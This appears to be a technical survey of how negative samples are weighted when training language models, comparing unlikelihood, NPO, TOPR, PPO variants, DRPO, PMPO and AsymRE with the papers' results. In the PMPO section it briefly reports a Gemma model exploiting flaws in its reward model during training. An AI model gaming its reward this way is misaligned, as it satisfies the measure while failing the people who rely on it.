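BNF protects near-certain tokens such as punctuation, which the unlikelihood loss would push down hard. But it starts at almost full strength on tokens that were already unlikely, and negative samples of this kind cause the most squeezing.

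Mao and colleagues trained three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared BNF with six other methods, including DPO and KTO, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Arena-Hard scores a model's chat responses by how often they beat another model's, and the win rates here are adjusted for length.

| Method | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9 | 78.5 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 |
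| KTO | 45.4 | 78.8 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 |

BNF kept most of DPO's gain in chat quality and lost much less mathematical accuracy. But KTO beat BNF on all four reasoning tests with this model, and with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.0 points under BNF and 0.5 under DPO. Mao and colleagues' conclusion that BNF harms reasoning least is therefore too strong. The results better support their other conclusion, that BNF offers a good compromise between chat quality and reasoning.

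### Where a bounded loss sends the probability

A floor limits how far training lowers the probability of a bad response, but it doesn't control which other responses gain that probability. All these methods multiply the plain negative gradient by a positive factor, which changes the size of the update for a single bad sample but not its direction. If the steps are small, training on that sample alone follows the same path with each method, but at a different speed.

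Suppose training penalises the third token in the earlier example, where the three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. By the time the third token's probability has halved, the second token's has fallen by about a quarter, whichever loss is used. With a step size of one, this takes less than one step with the plain term and about 55 steps with unlikelihood. In a run of ordinary length, unlikelihood lowers the second token's probability less than the plain term does only because it has barely started to suppress the third.

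With several samples, the factors change how much each sample contributes to the update, which can change its overall direction. But none of these penalties specifies a better answer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO, unlike DPO, doesn't require a developer to say what the model should answer instead. On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss produced fluent but incorrect answers about the forgotten authors. That suits the benchmark, since a model that had never seen those authors would also have to guess. In an assistant that people rely on, admitting ignorance would usually be better than inventing a fact.

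Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that purely negative updates, using NPO on TOFU's 5 percent task, moved a model steadily towards its eventual answers. The model's existing probabilities and shared parameters presumably determined those answers, since the training data included no alternative answers.

Zhang and colleagues show why a bounded loss can produce strange text. If a token has probability zero, the unlikelihood loss is the same whether the model spreads the remaining probability sensibly or puts it all on one absurd alternative. In their experiments, combining unlikelihood with ordinary training on acceptable tokens added stray double question marks to 1.1 percent of summaries and 5.4 percent of replies to online comments.

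Targeted negative training specifies the whole target distribution. At each position, it sets the bad token's probability under the original model to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Removing the third token in the example gives a target of about 0.909 and 0.091, so the second token's probability rises slightly instead of falling. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the model and this target, which keeps the model close to the original at positions without a bad token.

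On the comment task, Zhang and colleagues compared versions of each method that had cut toxic replies by at least 75 percent. Unlikelihood produced 1,122 stray double question marks, compared with 4 from the original model and 3 from the targeted version that stayed closest to the original replies. That version scored 61 out of 100 for similarity to those replies, and unlikelihood scored 37. The targeted method requires labels for individual bad tokens and a copy of the original model during training. In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter model, it struggled to reduce invented content by more than half. Unlikelihood reduced it further but produced more garbled text.

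## Shrinking the weight as a bad sample becomes unlikely

A bounded loss weakens the push on a bad response as that response becomes unlikely. A taper does this directly by multiplying the negative weight by a factor that goes to zero as the model stops producing the response. The most natural factor is the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y), which is 1 when the model is as likely as the data source to produce the response and 0.01 when it is a hundred times less likely.

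### Full importance weighting

Weighting every sample by this ratio restores the expected reward as the objective, so the objective has a finite maximum and the push on a bad response shrinks as the response becomes less likely. However, the weights can make the updates very noisy. Suppose that, for data from the source, each token's ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8. Over 200 tokens the weights still average 1, but more than half of the responses get a weight of 0.017 or less, and the standard deviation is about 50. A few responses with very large weights therefore dominate the update. Le Roux and colleagues point out that a single excessive ratio on a bad response can seriously damage the model.

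### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Truncated importance weighting caps the ratio at 1, which prevents enormous weights and still shrinks the weight as a response becomes less likely. But if the capped ratio is also applied to good responses, one that has become a hundred times less likely gets only 1 percent of its full weight, so the model is slow to relearn it.

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) therefore uses the truncated ratio only for bad responses. Good responses keep their full weight, as in fine-tuning. The gradient of its objective is

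∇J = Σ_{r≥0} μ(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) + Σ_{r<0} μ(y) min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) r(y) ∇log π(y)

One pass of training works as follows.

```
freeze a copy of the model as μ
sample responses from μ, score them, and store log μ(y)
for each batch:
    loss = 0
    for each response y with reward r:
        if r ≥ 0: weight = r
        else:     weight = r · min(1, exp(log π(y) − log μ(y)))
        treat weight as a constant
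        loss = loss − weight · log π(y) / length(y)
    take one gradient step on loss
```

The method differs from plain REINFORCE only in the line for negative rewards. It needs the source's stored probabilities but no KL penalty, so the frozen copy doesn't have to stay in memory during training.

Le Roux and colleagues also consider versions in which the weight on bad responses cannot fall below a limit a. They show in Proposition 3.2 that the objective is bounded if a is zero, but unbounded if a is above zero and any reward is negative. The loss on a single bad response shows why. When a is zero and the ratio is below 1, this loss is |r(y)|π(y), which cannot fall below zero. When a is 0.05, the weight stops shrinking once the response is twenty times less likely than at the source. From then on, the loss is the plain negative term multiplied by 0.05, which falls without limit as the response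 becomes less likely.

In the earlier three-response example, with the advantages as rewards, TOPR changes the third response's logit by about −0.74π(y) at each step once the response is rare. Discarding the response would change the logit by −0.44π(y). Both changes go to zero as the response's probability does, and both methods end with the same probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.

Maximising TOPR's objective is also safer than minimising the plain weighted loss. For good responses, the objective is the lower bound on the expected reward that justifies filtering. For bad responses, it equals their contribution to the expected reward, provided they are no more likely under the model being trained than under the source. Under that condition, the whole objective is a lower bound on the expected reward, so training cannot raise it forever without improving the model.

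Keeping the bad samples also affects responses outside the batch. Suppose a batch contains one right answer with weight +1 and one wrong answer with weight −1. The right answer changes the logit of an unsampled response v by −π(v), and the wrong answer changes it by +π(v), so the two cancel. Filtering out the wrong answer would leave only the −π(v) change. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that including both kinds of sample makes each update more localised. The cancellation weakens as the taper reduces the wrong answer's weight.

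### Stability on grade-school mathematics

Le Roux and colleagues also ran TOPR, PPO and DPO in the GSM8K experiment where plain REINFORCE ended with mostly invalid output. PPO soon stopped improving. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. Of the four methods, only TOPR substantially reduced the share of invalid answers. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the base model's accuracy.

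Another experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether solutions were correct. The share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2 percent before training to 0.9 percent afterwards. Negative weights had destroyed the answer format under plain REINFORCE, but with the taper, the model seems to have learned the format from them.

The evidence for truncation is less clear. With the default settings, untruncated importance weighting was as accurate as TOPR, although its gradients kept growing as the model moved away from the source. The growing gradients did limited damage because the software capped the overall gradient at 1 and only about a third of the solutions were wrong. Le Roux and colleagues then raised the share of wrong solutions to 60 percent and the gradient cap to 100. TOPR did worse than before but still improved on the base model. Untruncated weighting made the model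 worse, raising bad reasoning from 12 percent in the base model to 31 percent at the end of training.

The growing gradients in this test may have come largely from good samples, so the test doesn't show that large weights on bad samples caused the failure. The untruncated method also removed the cap on the ratios of right answers, which grow as the model learns those answers. Wrong answers mostly have ratios below 1, where the two methods are identical.

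A comparison with symmetric truncation, which truncates on both right and wrong answers, supports TOPR's asymmetry more directly. When wrong answers heavily outweighed right ones, training lowered the probability of most responses, including the right ones, and only TOPR recovered. When right answers had most of the weight, the two methods performed almost equally. TOPR did best when right answers made up 10 to 20 percent of the effective total. Symmetric truncation reached a slightly higher peak accuracy, so it may give up robustness for performance.

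### How PPO treats negative samples

PPO also uses the importance ratio, written ρ here, but it clips the objective instead of the weight. For each token it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) restricts the ratio to the range between those two limits, and ε is usually about 0.2. When A is negative, the minimum selects whichever of the two ratios is larger, with different results on the two sides of the range.

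If the bad token has become so much less likely that its ratio is below 0.8, the clipped value is the larger one. That value doesn't depend on the model, so the token contributes no gradient. If the ratio is above 0.8, the gradient has the full weight ρ, even above 1.2, because the upper limit never applies to a negative sample.

The lower cutoff explains why PPO stalled on fixed data. In Le Roux and colleagues' formula the ratio covers the whole response, and for a 150-token response it falls below 0.8 once each token is only 0.15 percent less likely, so most samples soon stopped contributing. Developers normally avoid this by replacing the source with the current model every few steps, which resets the ratio to 1. Huo and colleagues note that this limits how far the model moves between resets, but not how far it moves in total. If the same bad token stayed in the data, ten rounds could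 reduce its probability to about 11 percent of its original value. Ordinary PPO also draws fresh samples at each reset, and an unlikely response rarely appears in them.

Nothing limits the weight when the current model gives a token a higher probability than the source did. If the source gave a bad token a probability of 0.1 percent and the current model gives it 5 percent, the ratio is 50, and the token counts as much as fifty tokens with a ratio of 1.

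Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem while training an agent for the video game Honor of Kings. Their system drew data from many older versions of the agent at once, so some ratios were huge. They added a second clip for negative advantages:

max(min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), cA)

The dual-clip PPO paper sets c = 3, so the objective for a bad action stops changing once the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when sampled exceeds 3. This prevents a single bad action from dominating an update, but it also gives that action a gradient of zero, so the agent gets no correction from a bad action it has become much more likely to choose. Truncating the weight at 1, as TOPR does, would still reduce such an action's probability at ordinary strength.

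The finished agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against strong players. Ye and colleagues did not test the second clip separately, so how much it contributed is unknown. In a later test in *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), dual-clip PPO did slightly better than the original PPO.

### Moving PPO's limits

The lower limit determines how long a bad token continues to affect training. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) moved the two limits separately while training language models on outdated data. Raising the upper limit let in more low-probability tokens from good responses, which improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy. Relaxing the lower limit let in more low-probability tokens from bad responses, which worsened performance and made entropy collapse sooner.

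The second result fits the squeezing effect, since penalising an unlikely token mostly raises the probability of the model's most likely token. It is harder to reconcile with TOPR. If the lower limit were zero, a bad token's weight would stay equal to ρ as the token became less likely, which is importance weighting for single tokens. The difference may be because TOPR multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in a response. If each token of a 200-token answer has a ratio of 0.95, each token's weight is 0.95 under PPO but about 0.00004 under TOPR. Neither group tested this explanation.

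BAPO adjusts both limits for every batch. It starts from low values and raises them in small steps until tokens from good responses supply a chosen share of the loss. Raising the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, removes every bad token that has become more than 10 percent less likely. Xi and colleagues introduced this rule because bad tokens heavily outnumbered good ones in their runs, since the model failed often early in training and wrote longer answers to hard questions. BAPO outperformed fixed limits at each degree of staleness they tested.

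### Token ratios and whole responses

PPO and GRPO usually compute a separate ratio for each token, which ignores how likely the model is to reach that token. Suppose a bad answer begins with a token that the model has become a thousand times less likely to write, and every later token has a ratio of 1. Separate ratios leave the later tokens at full weight, although the model almost never reaches them. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, prove that the exact weight for a token is the product of all the ratios up to and including its own, which is 0.001 for every token in this example.

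The exact product did poorly in practice. Lei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on responses generated by versions of the model that were 64 to 79 updates old, with every weight capped at 5. They tried several ways of combining the ratios and compared the resulting models' average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Weight on each token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own ratio times the smallest earlier ratio | 58.3 |
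| Geometric mean of the ratios so far | 57.3 |
| Its own ratio only | 56.6 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios so far | 54.0 |
| Exact product of the ratios so far | 52.7 |

The best rule, MinPRO, also gives the later tokens in the example a weight of 0.001, but it doesn't use the long product. Each run's reported score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same tests, so the scores don't reflect any later collapse.

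A taper doesn't guarantee stable training. CISPO, the method that uses only the token's own ratio, has a lower limit of zero, so the weight of a bad token fades as the token becomes unlikely. But in another comparison by Lei and colleagues, its reward dropped abruptly and its entropy rose to extreme values, with both outdated and nearly fresh data. Squeezing would have lowered the entropy, so something other than pushing too hard on unlikely bad tokens probably caused this failure.

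### The exponential taper

Huo and colleagues base their taper on how unlikely a response is under the current model, without reference to its source. Their method, Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), computes the surprisal D = −log π(y) at every step and multiplies a negative weight by

exp(−λ · max(0, (D − τ)/c))

The factor is 1 until the surprisal reaches the threshold τ, then shrinks exponentially at a rate set by λ/c. For a softmax, the factor equals min(1, (e^τ π(y))^(λ/c)), so past the threshold it is proportional to a power of the probability. TOPR's factor is the special case in which λ/c is 1 and the threshold is the response's surprisal under the source. DRPO doesn't need the source's probabilities to set its threshold, so it can use data that lacks them.

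The taper slows the suppression of a bad response but doesn't stop it. Huo and colleagues prove that a token's probability after t steps eventually falls in proportion to t^(−c/λ), rather than exponentially. If λ/c is 1, taking ten times as many steps makes the token about ten times less likely. If λ/c is 0.5, it becomes about a hundred times less likely. Under NPO, the probability also eventually falls as a power of t, because NPO's factor also approaches a power of the probability.

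The guarantee is stronger for a Gaussian policy, such as the steering controller. The push from a bad action normally grows with the action's distance from the policy's centre, but the exponential factor shrinks faster than that distance grows. The centre therefore ends up within a fixed distance of the point that the good samples favour, however much the negative weight exceeds the positive weight. Multiplying all negative weights by a constant would give the same guarantee only if the constant made their total smaller than the positive total.

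The loss is bounded only if the factor shrinks fast enough as surprisal grows. Each unit of surprisal lowers the loss in proportion to the factor at that point, so the total possible fall is proportional to the area under the curve of the factor against surprisal. This area is finite for the exponential taper but infinite for a factor such as 1/(1 + D). Although that factor goes to zero, the loss can still fall without limit, at a slower and slower rate.

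Huo and colleagues compared both kinds of taper on Countdown, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the fixed collection of right and wrong solutions described earlier. Because the answers differ in length, they used average surprisal per token. The scores are averages over the last part of a 1,200-step run.

| Treatment of wrong answers | Pass@8 |
|---|---|
| Exponential taper (DRPO) | 15.7% |
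| Reciprocal taper, faster version | 14.5% |
| Variant of TOPR | 14.4% |
| AsymRE | 14.4% |
| All weights multiplied by 1/32 | 14.2% |
| Discarded | 14.0% |
| Reciprocal taper, slower version | 13.6% |
| DPO | 8.5% |

DPO clearly failed, collapsing at every setting Huo and colleagues tried. The differences among the other methods are too small to rank them. DRPO's lead of 1.3 points over TOPR and AsymRE amounts to six or seven of the 500 validation puzzles. Huo and colleagues used those puzzles to choose each method's settings, and the taper comparison used only two runs per setting.

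AsymRE's best baseline was −1, which gives wrong answers a weight of zero and makes the method almost the same as discarding them. The two scores still differ by 0.4 points, which gives a sense of the noise. The experimenters also modified TOPR. Because the data contained no source probabilities, they trained a second model to estimate them, and they raised the ratio to the power 0.25.

The version of DRPO that performed best had a threshold of zero, so it weakened every negative update from the start, although the method's rationale suggests leaving the likelier bad answers at full strength. With its settings, a wrong answer keeps about half its weight if its tokens have a typical probability of 50 percent, and about a ninth if that probability is 10 percent.

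DRPO scored a total of 698.8 on nine simulated locomotion tasks, where policies are Gaussian and the theory predicts the largest benefit. The best of three older methods had a published total of 698.5. Huo and colleagues also acknowledge that surprisal cannot show whether an unlikely bad sample is obsolete or still carries useful information.

### The weights compared

The next table shows how much of its original weight a bad sample keeps under each rule. A ratio of 10 means the sample has become ten times as likely as it was at the source. The exponential taper uses λ/c = 0.5 and a threshold equal to the source's surprisal, and the PPO rows use ε = 0.2. For NPO, the reference model replaces the source.

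| Rule | Ratio 10 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.001 | Loss bounded below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain negative weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Full importance weighting | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Yes |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Yes |
| TOPR with a lower limit of 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | No |
| PPO | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Dual-clip PPO, c = 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Exponential taper | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.03 | Yes |
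| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | Yes |

A single token reaches a ratio of 0.001 only when it becomes 1,000 times less likely, but a response of 1,000 tokens reaches it when each token becomes about 0.7 percent less likely. On long chains of reasoning, TOPR may therefore nearly discard bad samples after very little training. Le Roux and colleagues limited their responses to 512 tokens, so their results don't show how much of TOPR's benefit would remain with longer responses. A smaller exponent or an average over tokens keeps long bad samples in use for longer, but it also gives them more time to damage the model.

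## Adding imitation of good samples or a pull towards a reference model

An anchor is a term added to the loss to keep the model stable while the negative term still has an effect. It can train the model to imitate good responses or the whole dataset, or it can penalise distance from a reference model. Many anchors don't give the loss a minimum.

### The bad response itself needs positive weight

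In the three-response example with a baseline of 0.3, the third response has a net coefficient of −0.06. Imitating the other two responses, however strongly, doesn't change that. For the loss to have a minimum, the anchor must add at least 0.06 to the third response's coefficient, which means adding a small amount of imitation of the response that the negative term pushes away.

Imitating the whole dataset does this. The term −δ Σ μ(y) log π(y) adds δμ(y) to the coefficient of each response y. The third response makes up 0.2 of the data, so δ must be at least 0.3.

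A KL penalty can do the same, depending on the order of its two distributions. KL(π_ref‖π) equals −Σ π_ref(y) log π(y) plus a constant, so multiplying it by β adds βπ_ref(y) to every coefficient. Language model training more commonly uses KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the model's own responses and stays finite when the probability of one of them goes to zero. If the third response has fallen to one in a million, the reference model matches the data, and β is 1, then KL(π‖π_ref) raises the response's logit by about 0.00001 per step, while the negative weight lowers it by 0.06. KL(π_ref‖π) would raise it by 0.2. The weak pull from KL(π‖π_ref) isn't a problem on-policy, because the negative push fades too, but adding this penalty to a fixed-data loss can't give the loss a minimum.

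### PMPO and the strength of the pull

PMPO, a method from Google DeepMind, includes an anchor of the right kind. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, sort responses into accepted and rejected ones, which don't have to come in pairs. The loss is

L = −α · (mean of log π over accepted) + (1 − α) · (mean of log π over rejected) + β KL(π_ref‖π)

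The number α, between 0 and 1, balances the two kinds of sample.

The KL term follows from rewriting the filtering objective in terms of rejected responses. Filtering trains the model towards π_ref(y)p(y), the reference distribution reweighted by each response's chance of acceptance, p(y). If q(y) = 1 − p(y) is the chance of rejection, this target equals π_ref(y) − π_ref(y)q(y). Fitting the model to the first term makes it imitate the reference model, which is the role of the KL term, and the second term lowers the likelihood of rejected responses. Negative training with this KL term is therefore equivalent to filtering.

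How large β must be depends on how the rejected term is averaged. Suppose the samples come from the reference model, graders reject a share f of them, and training uses only the rejected ones (α = 0). If the average is over all samples, with accepted ones counting as zero, a response that graders always reject has the coefficient π_ref(y)(β − 1), so β must be at least 1. If the average is over only the rejected samples, each counts 1/f times as much, so the coefficient becomes π_ref(y)(β − 1/f) and β must be at least 1/f. That is 2 when graders reject half the samples and 10 when they reject a tenth. Including accepted samples in training lowers this second threshold to (1 − α)/f.

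Abdolmaleki and colleagues also derive a separate weight of 1/f for each prompt, but in practice they use one constant for all prompts. With β = 2, reject-only training would leave negative coefficients on every prompt where the model fails less than half the time.

A strong enough anchor also prevents squeezing. In the earlier example, with token probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, repeated updates against the third token nearly eliminated the second. Averaging over all samples with β = 1 gives coefficients of 0.90, 0.09 and 0, so the best model has probabilities of 0.909 and 0.091 for the first two tokens, the same target as in targeted negative training. Averaging over rejected samples alone would require β = 100 for the same result, because the model produces the third token only 1 percent of the time. With β = 2, the coefficients would be 1.80, 0.18 and −0.98, and gradient descent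 on free logits would give the first token all the probability.

### Computing the KL term

For a language model, PMPO computes the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response. Estimating it from only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens would take less computation.

Suppose a group has four responses, two of them rejected, and β is 2. The rejected term gives each rejected response a weight of −1/2. The estimate that takes less compute would give every response a weight of +2/4, or +1/2, which cancels the negative weight, so the model would only imitate the two accepted responses. The exact computation instead spreads the +1/2 over all tokens in proportion to their reference probabilities. A rejected token with a reference probability of 30 percent gets 0.15, for a net coefficient of −0.35, while its alternatives share +0.35, so the model can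 learn from the rejected response.

The same calculation shows that if only one sample reaches a given position, as is usual deep in a long response, the rejected token there keeps a negative coefficient even when β meets the threshold. The threshold guarantees a bounded loss only on average over many samples, so training for too long on one small batch could still push the log-probabilities of such tokens down without limit.

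### PMPO's experiments

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested the pull towards the reference model on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. At each state, they sampled four actions from the current policy and used a learned value function to label the best two as accepted and the other two as rejected. They varied β from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

Reject-only training needed a β above 1, and without the KL term it could collapse quickly. Accept-only training worked about equally well at every β. With both kinds of sample, the policy learned over a wider range of β, but it generally needed a β above 0.5 for its best results on all tasks.

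Half the actions are rejects, so for reject-only training the formula for an average over rejected samples alone gives a threshold of β = 2 for an action that is always among the worst two. An action rejected half the time needs only β = 1, which may explain why somewhat lower values worked. The experimenters also replaced the reference policy at regular intervals, so no single round of training ran long enough to fully exploit an unbounded loss.

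In a robot-stacking test on fixed data, a value function trained on 140,000 recorded episodes labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. The imitation term, which estimates the KL penalty from data, used all 140,000 episodes.

| Terms in the loss | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Imitation and accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
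| Imitation and rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The gain from rejected actions is large, but the comparison favours them. Accept-only training had at most 40,000 episodes, while the combination with imitation had 140,000. The value function could also have labelled the other 100,000 episodes, and filtering them all would have been a fairer baseline. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong. The result is most relevant when a developer has a large mixed dataset and can label only part of it.

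They also trained Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on 500,000 chat prompts. Gemma generated four responses to each prompt, and they accepted the two that a reward model scored highest and rejected the others. Training on both accepted and rejected responses raised the reward faster than training on either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO. Training on only rejected responses was stable only when β exceeded 1 − α, which is 1 in that case. This matches the threshold for an average over all samples.

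Midway through training, the version that used both kinds of response began to exploit flaws in the reward model, and GPT-4 preferred this version's answers to the original Gemma's less often than before. A KL term can keep the loss bounded without preventing this kind of reward hacking, particularly when the reference model is replaced during training, because each replacement lets the model move a little further from where it started.

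### Lowering the baseline

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) needs no separate anchor because lowering the baseline by δ already adds imitation of the data with weight δ, as the earlier split of the off-policy loss showed. The shift therefore serves the same purpose as β in PMPO, with the data source as the reference model.

Arnal worked out where training ends up for a softmax with free logits. If the baseline V is below the average reward in the data, V^μ, the final probability of response y is

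π*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (V^μ − V)

The constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is zero if no coefficient is negative, and otherwise it removes responses whose coefficients are positive but small. In the three-response example, the average reward is 0.68 and the formula gives the following results.

| Baseline | First response (reward 1.0) | Second (0.6) | Third (0.0) | Average reward |
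|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 68% | 27% | 5% | 0.85 |
| 0 | 74% | 26% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 93% | 7% | 0% | 0.97 |
| 0.45 to 0.68 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

When the baseline is above the average reward, the formula no longer applies, and the outcome can depend on the starting model. With a baseline of 0.8, the coefficients are +0.10, −0.06 and −0.16, and only the first response can keep any probability, whatever the starting probabilities. With a baseline of 1.0, the coefficients are 0, −0.12 and −0.20, so training only pushes responses down. The probability removed by negative updates goes mainly to responses that are already likely. If the model starts with 90 percent on the third response and 5 percent on each of the others, the third therefore ends up with all the probability, even though it has the lowest reward.

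Narrowing is harmless in the table because the surviving response is also the best. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives an example in which a worse response survives. Three responses have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the best makes up 10 percent of the data and the second-best 60 percent. With the average reward, 0.58, as the baseline, the coefficient is 0.042 for the best response and 0.132 for the second-best, so training converges on the second-best. By Arnal's formula, the best response survives only if the baseline is below 0.4. A baseline of 0.5 would raise the average reward from 0.58 to 0.8 but eliminate the best response, and sampling from the trained model could never recover it.

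Arnal proves that if each round trains to convergence on data from the previous round's model, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next as long as the baseline is below the average reward. Reaching the best possible reward requires the baseline to be below a second threshold, which depends on the data. A very low baseline meets both conditions but makes training slower.

A simulation with 100 possible actions showed the same pattern. The average reward in the data was about 0.54. Many actions survived when the baseline was just below this average, but only one survived when the baseline was at or above it. After 40 rounds of training, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to lower final rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

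### AsymRE on language models

Arnal then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, using eight answers per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. The answers came from a copy of the model that was updated only every 250 training steps, so most of the data were stale. The baseline was the group mean plus an adjustment.

As the adjustment rose towards zero from below, accuracy on the training problems tended to improve, and test accuracy improved less. With the adjustment at or above zero, both eventually collapsed, and the higher the adjustment, the sooner this happened. At exactly zero, the collapse came near the end of the run. Arnal repeated the comparison on Llama with seven runs at zero and seven at −0.1. All the runs at zero collapsed, while training at −0.1 was more stable.

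The theory predicts a loss of variety at this threshold, and the models' entropy did fall faster with higher baselines. The theory doesn't predict the drop in accuracy, since a single surviving answer could be correct. Arnal's explanation is that a language model needs variety to handle many different problems. Damage through shared parameters, as in the earlier example of the missing answer phrase, could also contribute to the drop.

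If half the answers to a problem are right, an adjustment of −0.1 only changes the weight of the right answers from +1 to +1.1 and the weight of the wrong answers from −1 to −0.9. If all eight answers are wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1, so the model learns to imitate mistakes on the problems that are hardest for it. The adjustment can delay or prevent a collapse within a run of ordinary length, but the loss remains unbounded because most wrong answers still have negative weights.

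AsymRE learned faster than GRPO in these experiments and reached higher accuracy, though Arnal cautions that definitive conclusions need further tests. Lei and colleagues found a much smaller benefit with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They set the baseline halfway between the group's mean reward and its lowest reward, which halves the weight of every wrong answer. They measured average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

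| Age of the data, in updates | GRPO | Lowered baseline | MinPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 47 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 59.4 |
| 64 to 79 | 47.0 | 47.2 | 58.3 |

Lowering the baseline added 2.0 points on the fresher data and 0.2 on the older data. On the fresher data, it raised the MATH500 score by 9 points but lowered the score on AIME 2025, a competition test, by about 4. MinPRO, which reduces a token's weight when the model has become less likely to write the text before it, gained more than 11 points in both settings. On stale data, correcting for the mismatch between the model and the source of the data seems to matter more than the balance between right and wrong answers. Lei and colleagues also divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which Arnal did not, so they didn't test the original method exactly.

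### Putting the distance into the reward

An anchor can also change each sample's weight according to how far its probability has moved. Online Policy Mirror Descent, a method from the developers of the Kimi models, adds (β/2)d² to the loss on each sample, where d is the change in the response's log-probability since the older model generated it. The weight on the response becomes A − βd. As training makes a bad response less likely, d falls and its negative weight moves towards zero. With A = −0.5 and β = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at d = −5, when the response is about 150 times less likely. If the probability falls further, the weight turns positive and training raises the probability again. Unlike PMPO's penalty, the squared term bounds the loss from below for any β above zero, because a square eventually outgrows any constant multiple of d.

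Cao and colleagues analyse a closely related method, which subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each reward and uses the group mean of the adjusted rewards as the baseline. In the three-response example, with β = 0.5 and the data distribution as the reference, the best model under this objective has probabilities of about 0.755, 0.204 and 0.041. The first response's adjusted reward is then 1 − 0.5 log(0.755/0.5), or 0.79, and the other two have the same value. Every advantage is zero, so training stops at this model whichever distribution the samples come from.

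They prove that an off-policy method of this general type can leave the best model in place only if it either weights by the full importance ratio or uses a KL term with a baseline equal to the common adjusted reward, which is 0.79 in the example. The group mean supplies that baseline automatically. The resulting update is also, up to a constant factor, gradient descent on the variance of the adjusted rewards, and a variance can't fall below zero.

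The proof assumes that the same actions always lead to the same next state. This holds when a model only writes text, since each token is added to the text before it. The assumption can fail for an agent whose web searches or tools return unpredictable results, because luck then makes some rewards higher than others even for the best model.

### Lowering the baseline as pessimism

The group-mean method's guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of every model that training could produce. Otherwise, the method may favour a model whose responses seem good only for lack of evidence. The standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed data, is pessimism, which means assuming the worst about whatever the data don't show.

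Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline implements this remedy. Under certain conditions, the model that minimises their loss with a lowered baseline is also the solution to a game. One player chooses a model to maximise the reward, and an opponent chooses the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. Responses that are rare in the data are risky for the first player, because the opponent can assign them low rewards. With the lowered baseline, the guarantee no longer requires the data to cover the responses of every possible model. The trained model does nearly as well as any alternative whose responses the data cover well.

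This result supports the idea behind AsymRE more than the method that Arnal tested. The theorem requires the KL term, which Arnal's loss lacks, and a set of possible models that is closed under a particular kind of averaging, which nothing ensures for a neural network. The shift in the theorem also shrinks as the amount of data grows. With eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, it would be about 0.004, less than a tenth of Arnal's 0.1 even after allowing for the difference in reward scales.

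### Likelihood terms added to DPO

DPO's loss can't go below zero, so it needs no anchor to stay bounded. But DPO can make preferred responses less likely, as it did in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. Adding a likelihood term can address this, even though that term puts no weight on the rejected response.

In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) found that DPO tends to lower the likelihood of preferred responses when the two responses in a pair are almost identical, as edited solutions to a mathematics problem often are. They introduced DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The penalty multiplies the upward push on that response by 1 + λ, where λ is an adjustable constant. Smaug-72B, trained this way, was the first open model to average more than 80 percent on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. It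 started from a model that already scored highly, so only part of that result is due to the new loss.

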